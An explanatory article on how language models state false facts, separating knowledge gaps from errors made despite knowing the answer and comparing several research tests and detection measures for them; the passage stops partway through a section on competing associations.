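# Telling knowledge gaps from confident errors in language model output

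## How a language model comes to state something false

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Developers train such models on very large collections of writing, which lets them answer many factual questions without looking anything up. Some of the answers are false, but they often sound as fluent and assured as the true ones, so a reader who does not already know the fact can't easily tell which are which. Researchers usually call the false output "hallucination", though they disagree about what the word covers.

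A language model may state something false because it never learned the fact in training, or because it learned something wrong. It may also fail to produce a fact that it does produce when someone words the question differently. These causes are easiest to tell apart in short claims with a single checkable answer, such as a person's birthplace.

### From word prediction to a factual answer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, illustrates the prediction step with the words "So long and thanks for". The example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. (It actually predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) It answers a question using only this process. After "Who wrote 'The Origin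 of Species'?" the most likely continuation is "Charles", and after "Charles" it is "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and a lot about Darwin.

The link between Darwin and the book is stored in the model's weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how the network turns input into output. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a real text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. The model can't reliably complete "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" without some trace of Virginia Woolf in its weights, so it learns facts along with language. The facts a model can draw from its weights, without search or documents, are its parametric knowledge.

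Training favours likely text without checking whether it is true. Likely text is true only to the extent that the training data are accurate and repeat a fact often enough for the network to learn it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use learning theory to show that details not repeated in the data lead to unavoidable errors, even when the data contain no mistakes.

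Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give an example that separates two routes to a false answer. With one correction, it consists of three sentences that a model might produce:

- "Barack Obama taught law in the city of Chicago." This is true.
- "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago." This is false, since his birthplace is Honolulu, but it draws on a real association between the man and the city.
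- "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of Portland." This is a guess about a little-known person.

The correction is to the true sentence, which originally said that Obama "studied" in Chicago. He studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. He taught in Chicago from 1992 to 2004, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Media Inquiries* page. The error illustrates how easily a strong association can be mistaken for a fact.

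Cheang and colleagues draw on earlier research to describe three steps by which a model correctly completes the sentence about Obama's birth with "Honolulu". The network processes text in layers, and each layer updates the list of numbers that represents each token. In the early layers, the numbers for "Barack Obama" come to encode attributes of Obama. In the middle layers, attention, the mechanism that moves information from one position in the text to another, carries those attributes to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. The upper layers then extract the attribute that the sentence calls for. Because Obama and Chicago occur together so often in the training text, the same process can produce "Chicago" instead. For Brenda Johnston, the model has little information to carry forward, so it spreads the probability over many cities that fit the sentence equally well.

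The way the program picks from these probabilities also affects what a user sees. Greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting known as temperature, which lecture slides from the University of Washington describe, controls how far the draws spread. If s(w) is the network's raw score for token w and T is the temperature, then

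P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens w′. Suppose three cities have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The answers now agree with each other more often, although the weights are the same as before.

The two false sentences behave differently under repeated sampling. If a model puts 0.9 on Chicago as Obama's birthplace, five separate samples will all be Chicago 59% of the time. If it spreads its probability evenly over ten cities for Brenda Johnston, five samples will all agree about once in 10,000 tries. A wrong answer that recurs when someone asks the same model the same question again is called a repeated error, or systematic error, and one that changes from sample to sample is called a varying error. Greedy decoding returns the same answer every time, even when the model is guessing, so repetition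 under greedy decoding can't distinguish the two kinds of error.

### Whether the model held the answer, and how certain it was

In the Brenda Johnston example, the model lacks the fact and wavers, which reveals the error. Not all errors follow this pattern, because whether a model has the right answer is separate from how strongly it favours a wrong one. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by both.

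On the knowledge axis, an error despite knowledge is a wrong answer to a question that the same model answers correctly under other conditions. When Simhi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, for the national animal of Greenland, it correctly answered "polar bear". When they placed an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate before the question and changed the worked examples that came with it, the model answered "Arctic fox". Much larger models also make such errors. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in a test drawn from Wikipedia but failed to recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. A knowledge gap is an error made where tests find no sign that the model holds the right answer. The definition relies on tests because nobody can read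 a fact directly from the model's weights, and a different test may find knowledge that an earlier one missed.

Certainty means how strongly a model favours its answer. The simplest measure is the probability of the answer's first token. Another is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens. If a model gives Chicago 0.7 and Honolulu 0.2, the first measure is 0.7 and the second is 0.5. For a third measure, semantic entropy, researchers sample several answers, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups. All three measures give a number on a scale, so what counts as "high" or "low" certainty depends on the threshold a researcher chooses.

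Crossing the two axes gives four kinds of error.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Error despite knowledge** | A model that can answer "polar bear" gives "Arctic fox" as Greenland's national animal in nearly every sample | A model that can answer "Indian Ocean" places the Java Trench in the Pacific, with the Indian Ocean a close second |
| **Knowledge gap** | A model that never produces "Honolulu" in any test gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace in nearly every sample | A model with almost nothing on Brenda Johnston gives "Portland", then other cities when asked again |

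The animal and the ocean are real wrong answers from Simhi and colleagues, who list them without certainty scores, so their placement in the columns is only illustrative. The birthplaces are hypothetical and also only illustrative.

The Brenda Johnston example leaves out the lower left cell, where a model lacks the right answer but still puts nearly all its probability on a wrong one. This can happen because the model learned a falsehood or because a strong association supplies an answer. High certainty therefore doesn't prove knowledge, and a knowledge gap can be a confident error. A false sentence alone also doesn't show whether the model has the right answer stored. "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago" is a knowledge gap if the model never produces Honolulu, but an error despite knowledge if the model produces Honolulu when the question is phrased differently. The difference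 matters in practice because Calderon and colleagues argue that missing facts call for more training data or a larger model, while facts that a model stores but fails to recall call for better ways of getting at them.

### Certainty and the wording of an answer

Simhi and colleagues label the lower right cell "informed hedging", a slightly unfortunate name, since an answer in that cell need not contain a hedge. Stated confidence, meaning how sure the wording sounds, is separate from certainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond with a date only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Three samples are few, but three different dates point to low certainty, even though each answer was a bare date. The requested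 format didn't allow a "perhaps", but it did allow abstention, which means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know".

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's wording should match its certainty. It should sound sure only when it would probably give the same answer again, and hedge when another sample might contradict it. Current models do this poorly, and instructions alone do not seem to fix the problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which even heavy prompt engineering failed to close the gap between wording and internal confidence. Even a perfect match would not prevent every error. If a model assigned a probability of 0.9 to Chicago as Obama's birthplace, naming Chicago without a hedge would accurately reflect its confidence but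 still be false.

"Confident error" can mean a wrong answer with high measured certainty or a wrong answer without a hedge, and the birthday guesses count only in the second sense. "Hallucination" is used even more loosely. Simhi and colleagues apply it to any answer that differs from the reference answer in their datasets, while Yona and colleagues reserve it for incorrect information given without appropriate qualification. By the narrower definition, a wrong answer such as "Possibly Portland, but I am not sure" is an acceptable guess, so a developer could lower a model's hallucination rate in this sense by adding hedges, without correcting any facts.

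### Detectors and the measures used to judge them

A detector is a method that scores how likely an answer is to be wrong. Some detectors use the certainty measures above. Others use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers its layers compute while it processes a text. Either way, someone has to choose a threshold, and the detector flags any answer that scores above it.

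Suppose a detector scores ten answers, five right and five wrong, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion. The right answers get 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The wrong ones get 0.1, 0.55, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The one at 0.9 is Brenda Johnston's Portland, and the one at 0.1 is Obama's birth in Chicago. A threshold of 0.5 catches every error except the Chicago one. It also flags the right answer at 0.7 as wrong, which is a false alarm. To catch the Chicago error too, the threshold would have to fall below 0.1, which would raise the number of false alarms from one to four.

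No threshold is inherently correct. Simhi and colleagues, who score certainty instead of suspicion, choose the one that minimises the total of wrong answers classed as certain and right answers classed as uncertain. The same rule applied to the ten answers gives a threshold between 0.4 and 0.55, with two mistakes in total. Simhi and colleagues also balance the numbers of right and wrong answers before setting the threshold, because errors were relatively rare in their data. A threshold fitted to the natural mix would mostly have favoured classifying right answers correctly and let more wrong ones pass as certain.

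Each threshold gives a different result, so researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all thresholds. The curve plots the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, with ties counted as half. The ten answers make 25 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 19/25, or 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

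AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration applies when the score is a confidence, meaning a stated probability that the answer is right. A model is perfectly calibrated if the share of right answers at each confidence level equals that confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 90 of them are right, and gives another 100 a confidence of 0.5 and 50 of them are right. Its calibration is perfect, but using lower confidence as the sign of an error gives an AUROC of only about 0.74. Ten of the wrong answers have the same 0.9 confidence as 90 right ones, so no confidence threshold can separate them.

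In an extreme case described by Yona and colleagues, a model that is right 60% of the time assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and any threshold flags either all the answers or none. The opposite can also happen. If every right answer scores 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51, the AUROC is 1.0 and the scores would detect errors perfectly, but as probabilities they are far off for both groups.

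## How researchers test whether a model holds the right answer

Researchers infer whether a model holds the right answer from its behavior. They ask for the same fact several times, change the wording or the text around the question, and note whether the right answer ever appears. They must decide which changes still count as asking for the same fact and how many right answers count as knowledge. Three research groups have made these choices differently, so one group may classify a wrong answer as a knowledge gap while another classifies the same answer as an error despite knowledge.

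### Six answers to the same question

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-stage test, which *HACK* (Simhi and colleagues, 2025) develops further. Three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions.

In the first stage, researchers give the model three worked examples and then the question. The model answers once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and a program checks whether each answer exactly matches the reference answer. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six are right, and as not knowing it if none are. On TriviaQA, the models got all six right for 65–67% of the questions and none right for 29–32%. On Natural Questions, they got all six right for 31–35% and none right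 for 60–64%. Researchers drop the remaining 3–5% of questions, where only some answers were right, from the rest of the test.

The low temperature helps keep that middle group small. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a single wrong answer 0.8, and each answer is one token long. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.06. Greedy decoding returns the wrong answer, and all five samples miss the right one 74% of the time. The test would usually classify this as a knowledge gap, although the model gives the right answer in one out of five tries at a temperature of 1. Such cases may be rare in practice, since Simhi and colleagues found in 2024 that other temperatures and numbers of samples led to similar classifications. Exact matching can also reject a right answer that is worded unexpectedly. When the researchers read 40 answers that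 the program had marked as wrong, they found one that was essentially right.

In the second stage, the researchers take the questions that a model answered correctly all six times and try to make it fail by changing only the text before each question. One version is an instruction to be accurate, and another imitates a hesitant user. A third is a story, with typing errors, about a weak student called Bob who only needs to pass a test. A fourth resembles the instructions a developer might give an ordinary assistant. The models then answered between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions incorrectly, depending on the model, dataset and version.

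The instruction to be accurate caused errors on 4.0–11.9% of the questions, not much less than the story about Bob did. In the 2024 paper, Simhi and colleagues also put three false answers before the question, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H, and the error rate rose to 11–24%. The same model also misses different facts under different prompts. Of the questions a model missed with at least one of two prompts, it missed only 29–47% with both, so a researcher who tries one new prompt will find only some of the facts that the model can fail to produce.

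To check the split between missing and present knowledge, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which means changing a model's activations while it writes an answer. They recorded activations at the end of many right answers and many wrong ones, averaged each set, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations on new questions:

E′ = E + α(F − H)

Here E is the original activation, F is the mean for right answers, H is the mean for wrong answers and α sets the steering strength. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already holds the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of errors despite knowledge but only 5–7% of knowledge gaps. The 2024 paper had used a simpler check, adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text", which corrected 9–51% of errors despite knowledge and 1–3% of gaps.

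Both checks support the split for groups of questions, but they can't show which kind of error a single wrong answer is. Steering failed to repair about four out of five errors despite knowledge, so a failed repair doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. A successful repair doesn't prove knowledge either, because pushing the model towards a different answer will sometimes produce the right one by chance. Errors despite knowledge also have an advantage in the comparison, because the model had answered those questions correctly before the prompt changed. Anything that weakens the effect of the new prompt may therefore bring the old answer back. Simhi and colleagues also note that they provoked these errors, and that errors in ordinary use may have different causes.

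### Rewording the question until the right answer appears

HACK does not retest a question when none of the model's six answers is right, even though the model might answer correctly if the question were worded differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) therefore start from the wrong answer and look for any equivalent prompt that corrects it. They argue that researchers too often skip this step. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they reviewed, 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge or retraining, and most of those had never tested whether rewording the prompt would correct the errors.

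Kim and colleagues call the set of alternative prompts V(Q), where Q is the question. It combines three kinds of change: paraphrases that add no hints, instructions such as "Return a concise answer only", and decoding settings such as the temperature. The full version has 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings, which makes 450 combinations for each question. If the model answers the original prompt correctly, there is no error to classify. If it doesn't, the question gets one of three labels:

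- *Semantic illusion*: the model gives the right answer under at least one condition in V(Q).
- *Expressed uncertainty*: the model never gives the right answer, but under at least one condition it hedges or declines to answer.
- *Confabulation*: the model gives a wrong answer without a hedge under every condition.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A semantic illusion is thus an error made despite knowing the right answer. The other two labels apply where no prompt produced the right answer, so both may point to a knowledge gap.

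Kim and colleagues applied the labels to wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. They then added a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Semantic illusions rose only slightly, to 64%, while confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. With this option, the models expressed uncertainty on most of the questions where no rewording corrected the error. This doesn't show that they would do so in ordinary use, because a single hedge under any condition is enough for the expressed uncertainty label.

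Testing each question with 450 prompts would take a lot of compute, but Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for fairly stable labels. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. If each paraphrase had an independent 17% chance of success, all ten would fail 16% of the time; at 13%, they would fail 25% of the time. Ten paraphrases therefore find most of the recoverable errors, and each additional one finds few more.

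Kim and colleagues measured this by drawing smaller sets from their 30 paraphrases and comparing the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten paraphrases, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reached roughly 0.8. Ten paraphrases therefore do nearly as well as these 30, but the comparison doesn't test how the 30 compare with all the other ways of asking. If a model gives a fact in response to only one wording out of 50, ten paraphrases will miss it 82% of the time, and 30 will still miss it 55% of the time.

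Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on knowledge that prompts can't reach, because a new paraphrase may produce a right answer and turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion. The reverse can't happen, since a right answer stays in the record once observed. These right answers don't seem to come from hints in the paraphrases. Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer after the original question with its probability after each paraphrase, and the typical difference was close to zero. They then used the labels to compare how well 14 published methods detect or correct each kind of error.

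### Two meanings of "confabulation"

In medicine, confabulation means the false memories that some patients produce to fill gaps, without intending to deceive. Language model researchers have borrowed the word for two different kinds of error. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. They exclude wrong answers that a model gives consistently, for instance because it learned them from false data. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists through every change of wording, instruction and decoding setting.

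Some errors count as confabulations under only one of the two definitions. If a model always places Barack Obama's birth in Chicago and never produces Honolulu, the error is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. If the model's samples switch between Chicago and Honolulu, Farquhar and colleagues would call the wrong answers confabulations, whereas Kim and colleagues would call the error a semantic illusion. Both groups would use the word "confabulation" if the model placed Brenda Johnston in Portland, then Denver, then Tampa, and never hedged or gave the right city, because Kim and colleagues require only that every answer be wrong, not that the wrong answers match. A detector that does well on confabulations in one sense may therefore do badly on them in the other.

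### Completing the passage that contains the fact

Paraphrasing a question many times still gives the model only a question, without surrounding text. In training, the fact usually appeared within a longer text, and a similar text may help the model recall it. Calderon and colleagues base their test on this idea, and they classify facts instead of questions.

They define a fact as a connection between two things, in the order in which a source text mentions them. One of their examples comes from the Wikipedia page on the Scottish band Love and Money, whose founding members included the bassist Bobby Paterson. To answer a direct question, the model has to name the bassist when given the band, and to answer a reverse question, it has to name the band when given the bassist.

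To find out whether a model has stored the fact, which they call encoding, the researchers use two prompts. One is the Wikipedia passage cut off just before "Bobby Paterson", for the model to continue. The other is the same passage with a question about the bassist in place of the unfinished sentence. To find out whether the model knows the fact, they remove the passage and ask four questions, two direct and two reverse, with different wordings. The model answers each prompt eight times at a temperature of 1, and the score of a prompt q is

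g(q) = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers).

Answers that are only partly right, or that a grader can't judge, drop out of the calculation. The two definitions are then:

- *Encoded*: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts with the passage.
- *Known*: g(q) > 0.5 for every one of the four questions without it.

Calderon and colleagues require a correct answer to at least one prompt for encoding, but to every one for knowledge. They reason that one success in a favourable context is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, whereas someone who knows a fact should be able to give it however the question is asked. They test knowledge both with and without thinking, which here means writing out intermediate text before answering. They never allow thinking on the encoding prompts, because a model could use it to work out an answer that it hadn't stored.

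To run the test at scale, they built a benchmark called WikiProfile. They took the introductions of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, select facts and write the questions. Each answer had to follow uniquely from the text before it without being easy to guess. The pipeline checked the questions with Google Search and discarded a fact if any of its questions was ambiguous or had several answers. The researchers then examined the 237 facts on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43. The finished benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the six described above and four multiple-choice versions. Thirteen models gave more than four million answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with it on 98.2% of a sample.

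The table shows how Calderon and colleagues classify the facts for four of the models, in per cent.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 |
| Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 |
| Encoded, not known even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 |
| Not encoded, known with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
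| Not encoded, not known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts, while GPT-5.2, also a recent release, had encoded 92%. Without thinking, models miss more facts because they fail to recall them than because they never encoded them. Thinking recovered 58% of the encoded facts that Gemini 3 Pro had otherwise failed to recall, and 64% for GPT-5. Across all the models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of such facts, compared with less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded.

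Thinking could raise the scores without improving recall, by making the answers more varied so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by luck. But luck would rarely make nearly all eight answers right, and models trained to think achieved that more often when they were allowed to think. Gemma 3 models, which think only when a prompt tells them to reason step by step, became less consistent, so luck may explain some of their gains. Thinking might also let a model deduce a fact from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider recall the simpler explanation, because their questions need no chain of reasoning and because thinking helps far more with encoded facts. They concede that the second argument isn't decisive, since a model that never stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to deduce it.

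Models most often fail to recall a fact when the question differs from their training data. For facts from the most visited fifth of the pages, Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% and could recall 85% of those without thinking. For the least visited fifth, it had encoded 94.5% but could recall only 63% of those. Reverse questions are also harder. GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and the reverse questions for 74%. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no longer harder for any of the 13 models and were easier for most, so the models could recognise many answers that they failed to produce.

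Phrasing can matter a great deal for a single error and hardly at all for a model's average score. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stay close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, ran 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect of phrasing. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates. If one wording makes a model miss ten facts and another makes it miss ten different ones, the rates are identical, even though each wording would correct ten errors made under the other. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, looked only at questions that a model had already answered wrongly, and they tried many more wordings.

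### One question, three verdicts

An invented example shows how far the tests' results can differ. Suppose a little-known Scottish composer called Edda Marlow was born in the small town of Selkirk. Someone asks a model, "In which town was the composer Edda Marlow born?" and it answers "Edinburgh". The table shows the results researchers might get from running all three tests on this error.

| Test | What the model does | Verdict |
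|---|---|---|
| Six answers to the same question | It says "Edinburgh" six times | Missing knowledge |
| Ten paraphrases | It says "Edinburgh" nine times and "Selkirk" once | Semantic illusion, so an error despite knowledge |
| Source passage, then four questions | It completes the passage with "Selkirk" in seven of eight samples, but without the passage it fails the reverse questions even with thinking | Encoded but not known |

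The results differ because some tests are stricter than others. Simhi and colleagues use one wording and low-temperature samples, which rarely depart from the model's most likely answer. Kim and colleagues accept one success in any wording. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if either of two passage prompts succeeds, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly.

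The disagreement can also be reversed. Suppose the model answers "Selkirk" six times out of six but can't answer "Which Scottish composer was born in Selkirk in 1891?" Simhi and colleagues would say that the model knows the fact, while Calderon and colleagues would say that it doesn't. Kim and colleagues would find no error to classify, since the original answer was right.

Each of these verdicts is correct by its own definition, and which one is useful depends on the purpose. A user deciding whether to rephrase a question needs the paraphrase test. A developer deciding whether to add training data needs to know whether the model has stored the fact at all, so the source passage is more informative. A study of how prompts cause errors needs questions that the model can normally answer, and the rule of six right answers out of six selects them.

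### Lucky guesses and helpful passages

All three tests treat a right answer as evidence of knowledge, but a model can also be right by luck. The six-out-of-six rule guards well against scattered guesses, since a model choosing at random among ten equally likely towns would name the right one six times in a row about once in a million attempts. It doesn't guard against a guess that the model repeats every time. If a different obscure composer was born in Edinburgh, a model that answers "Edinburgh" for every Scottish composer would score six out of six without having any information about that person. Reverse questions would expose this habit, because always answering "Edinburgh" doesn't help the model produce the composer's name.

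A model is more likely to pass the paraphrase test by luck, since one right answer is enough. Suppose a model knows nothing about Edda Marlow but names Selkirk in 5% of its guesses about Scottish composers. If the guesses are independent, it has a 40% chance of naming Selkirk at least once in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Using more paraphrases therefore uncovers more stored facts but also lets more guesses pass as knowledge. The risk is greatest for questions with few plausible answers, such as someone's nationality, and small for exact dates.

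Lucky guesses also weaken the upper bound that Kim and colleagues describe. The share of confabulations is at least as large as the share of questions the model would get wrong under every possible wording. But if some of the semantic illusions are lucky guesses, it can be smaller than the share of facts the model lacks. A researcher could estimate the size of this problem by giving the model the same paraphrases with the names of other Scottish composers. If the model answered "Selkirk" as often for them as for Edda Marlow, the one "Selkirk" in the example would not be evidence that the model knew the answer.

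A source passage that helps a model remember an answer may also help it infer one. Suppose the passage about Edda Marlow reads, "The daughter of a mill owner in the Scottish Borders, she was born in". Only a few towns fit, and a model could choose Selkirk without having stored anything about her. To guard against this, Calderon and colleagues select answers that are hard to guess, rule out thinking and require more than half of the gradable answers to be right. The strongest models still appear to have encoded nearly all the facts when the required share rises to 99%. This stricter threshold removes unstable guesses but not inferences that the model makes every time.

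Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, reached the threshold for only 14% of the facts when given the same passages, which suggests that most passages don't simply give the answer away. But larger models are better at using clues, so some of their advantage may come from inference. Passages about events after a model's training data ended would be a direct control, because the model could complete them correctly only by using the context or by guessing.

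The opposite mistake, in which the passage fails to bring out a stored fact, seems rare among facts that the models can recall. In every model, fewer than 0.5% of the facts counted as known without thinking but not encoded. The models could still store facts that neither the passage nor the questions bring out.

### Knowledge that prompts may miss

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, argue that models do hold such facts. For each question, they collect right and wrong candidate answers and score each one. They measure a model's knowledge of the fact as the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher, which doesn't require the model to produce that answer by itself. If the only right answer scores higher than seven of nine wrong ones, the result is 7/9, or 0.78.

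The scores can be external or internal. External scores use the probabilities that the model assigns to the words of an answer, which determine what it writes. A probe computes internal scores from the model's activations. In three open models, the internal scores indicated 40% more knowledge on average than the external ones. For some questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. The six-answer test would almost certainly indicate a knowledge gap for those questions.

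This is evidence that a model can fail a behavioural test on a fact it has stored, and Simhi and colleagues acknowledge in *HACK* that their method may misclassify such cases. It is less clear how much knowledge the models hide. Researchers train the probe on answers marked as right or wrong, so it may learn which kinds of answer tend to be right as well as what the model has stored about a particular fact. The probe also judges answers that someone has supplied, and recognising a right answer in a list is easier than producing it, as the multiple-choice results of Calderon and colleagues show for reverse questions.

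Calderon and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model could produce the supposedly hidden facts in the right context. Sampling one question 1,000 times doesn't test this, because the wording stays the same and the prompt includes no source passage. Researchers could give the model a suitable passage to complete for each fact that only the probe detects. If the model completed the passages correctly, and couldn't have inferred the answers from the context, this would show that prompting can elicit the facts. If it failed, either the model might hold knowledge that these prompts can't elicit, or the probe might be responding to something other than the stored fact.

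## Why some wrong answers are confident and repeated

Asking a question again can expose a wrong answer that changes from one sample to the next. But some wrong answers stay the same, and models give them with high certainty even to questions they can answer correctly. Research points to two main causes. The model may follow a strong association that competes with the right answer, or it may have learned a falsehood from its training text.

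### How common confident errors are

In one part of *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues measured how certain models were when they gave wrong answers despite knowing the right ones. They provoked these errors with 56 realistic introductions, in seven groups, placed before questions the models could answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in a base version, which only continues text, and an instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests.

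The researchers measured certainty in each wrong answer by first-token probability, by the gap between the top two probabilities and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold for "certain" where it misclassified the fewest answers. Depending on the model, dataset and measure, 9–43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer were certain. For the base version of Mistral, the share was 18% on TriviaQA and 40% on Natural Questions by first-token probability, and 11% and 20% by semantic entropy. Other thresholds changed the percentages, but a substantial share of these errors were still certain.

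These are shares of the errors, which were a minority of the answers. If a model misses 10% of the questions it can answer and is certain in 30% of those misses, it makes a confident error on 3% of those questions.

Confident errors also tend to recur on the same questions. Simhi and colleagues compared the sets of questions a model got confidently wrong under pairs of prompt groups. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of questions in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, two sets of 20 questions that share eight have a similarity of 8/32, or 25%. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the similarity was 26–41%, compared with 5–14% for random sets of errors of the same size. With certainty measured by semantic entropy, it was 13–27%, compared with 4–10% for random sets. If high certainty were measurement noise, the confident errors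 would overlap no more than the random sets. The comparison is by question, so it doesn't show that the model gave the same wrong answer each time.

Instruction tuning seems to make models more certain of their errors. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors reached 0.9 or more. A fixed cutoff of 0.8 would therefore let through more of the tuned model's errors. The share of errors above the fitted threshold didn't rise consistently with tuning, probably because the threshold differs for each model. For Mistral, it rose from 18% to 22% on TriviaQA but fell from 40% to 29% on Natural Questions.

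Greater size didn't remove the problem in the models that Simhi and colleagues tested, as Gemma-2-27B gave its wrong answers with slightly higher certainty than Gemma-2-9B. Both models are small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to the strongest models.

### Remedies that miss confident errors

A remedy can correct or block most errors and still miss most of the confident ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors despite knowledge, 30 of them with high certainty. If a remedy catches 63 of the 70 uncertain errors and six of the 30 certain ones, it catches 69% overall but only 20% of the certain ones. Simhi and colleagues call the second figure the CM-Score, after "certainty misalignment", their name for a confident error despite knowledge:

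CM-Score = |M ∩ C| / |C|

Here C is the set of confident errors the model makes despite knowing the right answer, and M is the set of errors that the remedy addresses, usually by making the model abstain. A strict version of the score includes an error in C only if it counts as certain on all three measures, while a looser version requires just one.

Simhi and colleagues compared several remedies on Natural Questions. Prompts, including one that tells the model to reflect on its answer, had the lowest CM-Scores. Methods that abstain when the model's certainty is low came next, doing well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. Probes trained on the models' activations scored higher and did almost as well on confident errors as on errors in general. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training examples to 65% improved the score by another 1–5%.

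Certainty-based methods did poorly partly because C, by definition, contains only answers with high measured certainty. That doesn't explain the result for the prompts, which did worst of all. A method that abstains on every question gets a perfect CM-Score, so the score means little without the share of right answers that the method keeps, which Simhi and colleagues also report.

### When the wrong association wins

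Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, offer an explanation for why a model can be confidently wrong about something it knows. In one of their questions, a model has to choose which of two musicians, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with the label Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men were associated with the label, but only Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model chose Clapton, possibly because it had learned a much stronger link between the label and Clapton, which outweighed the clue that excludes him.

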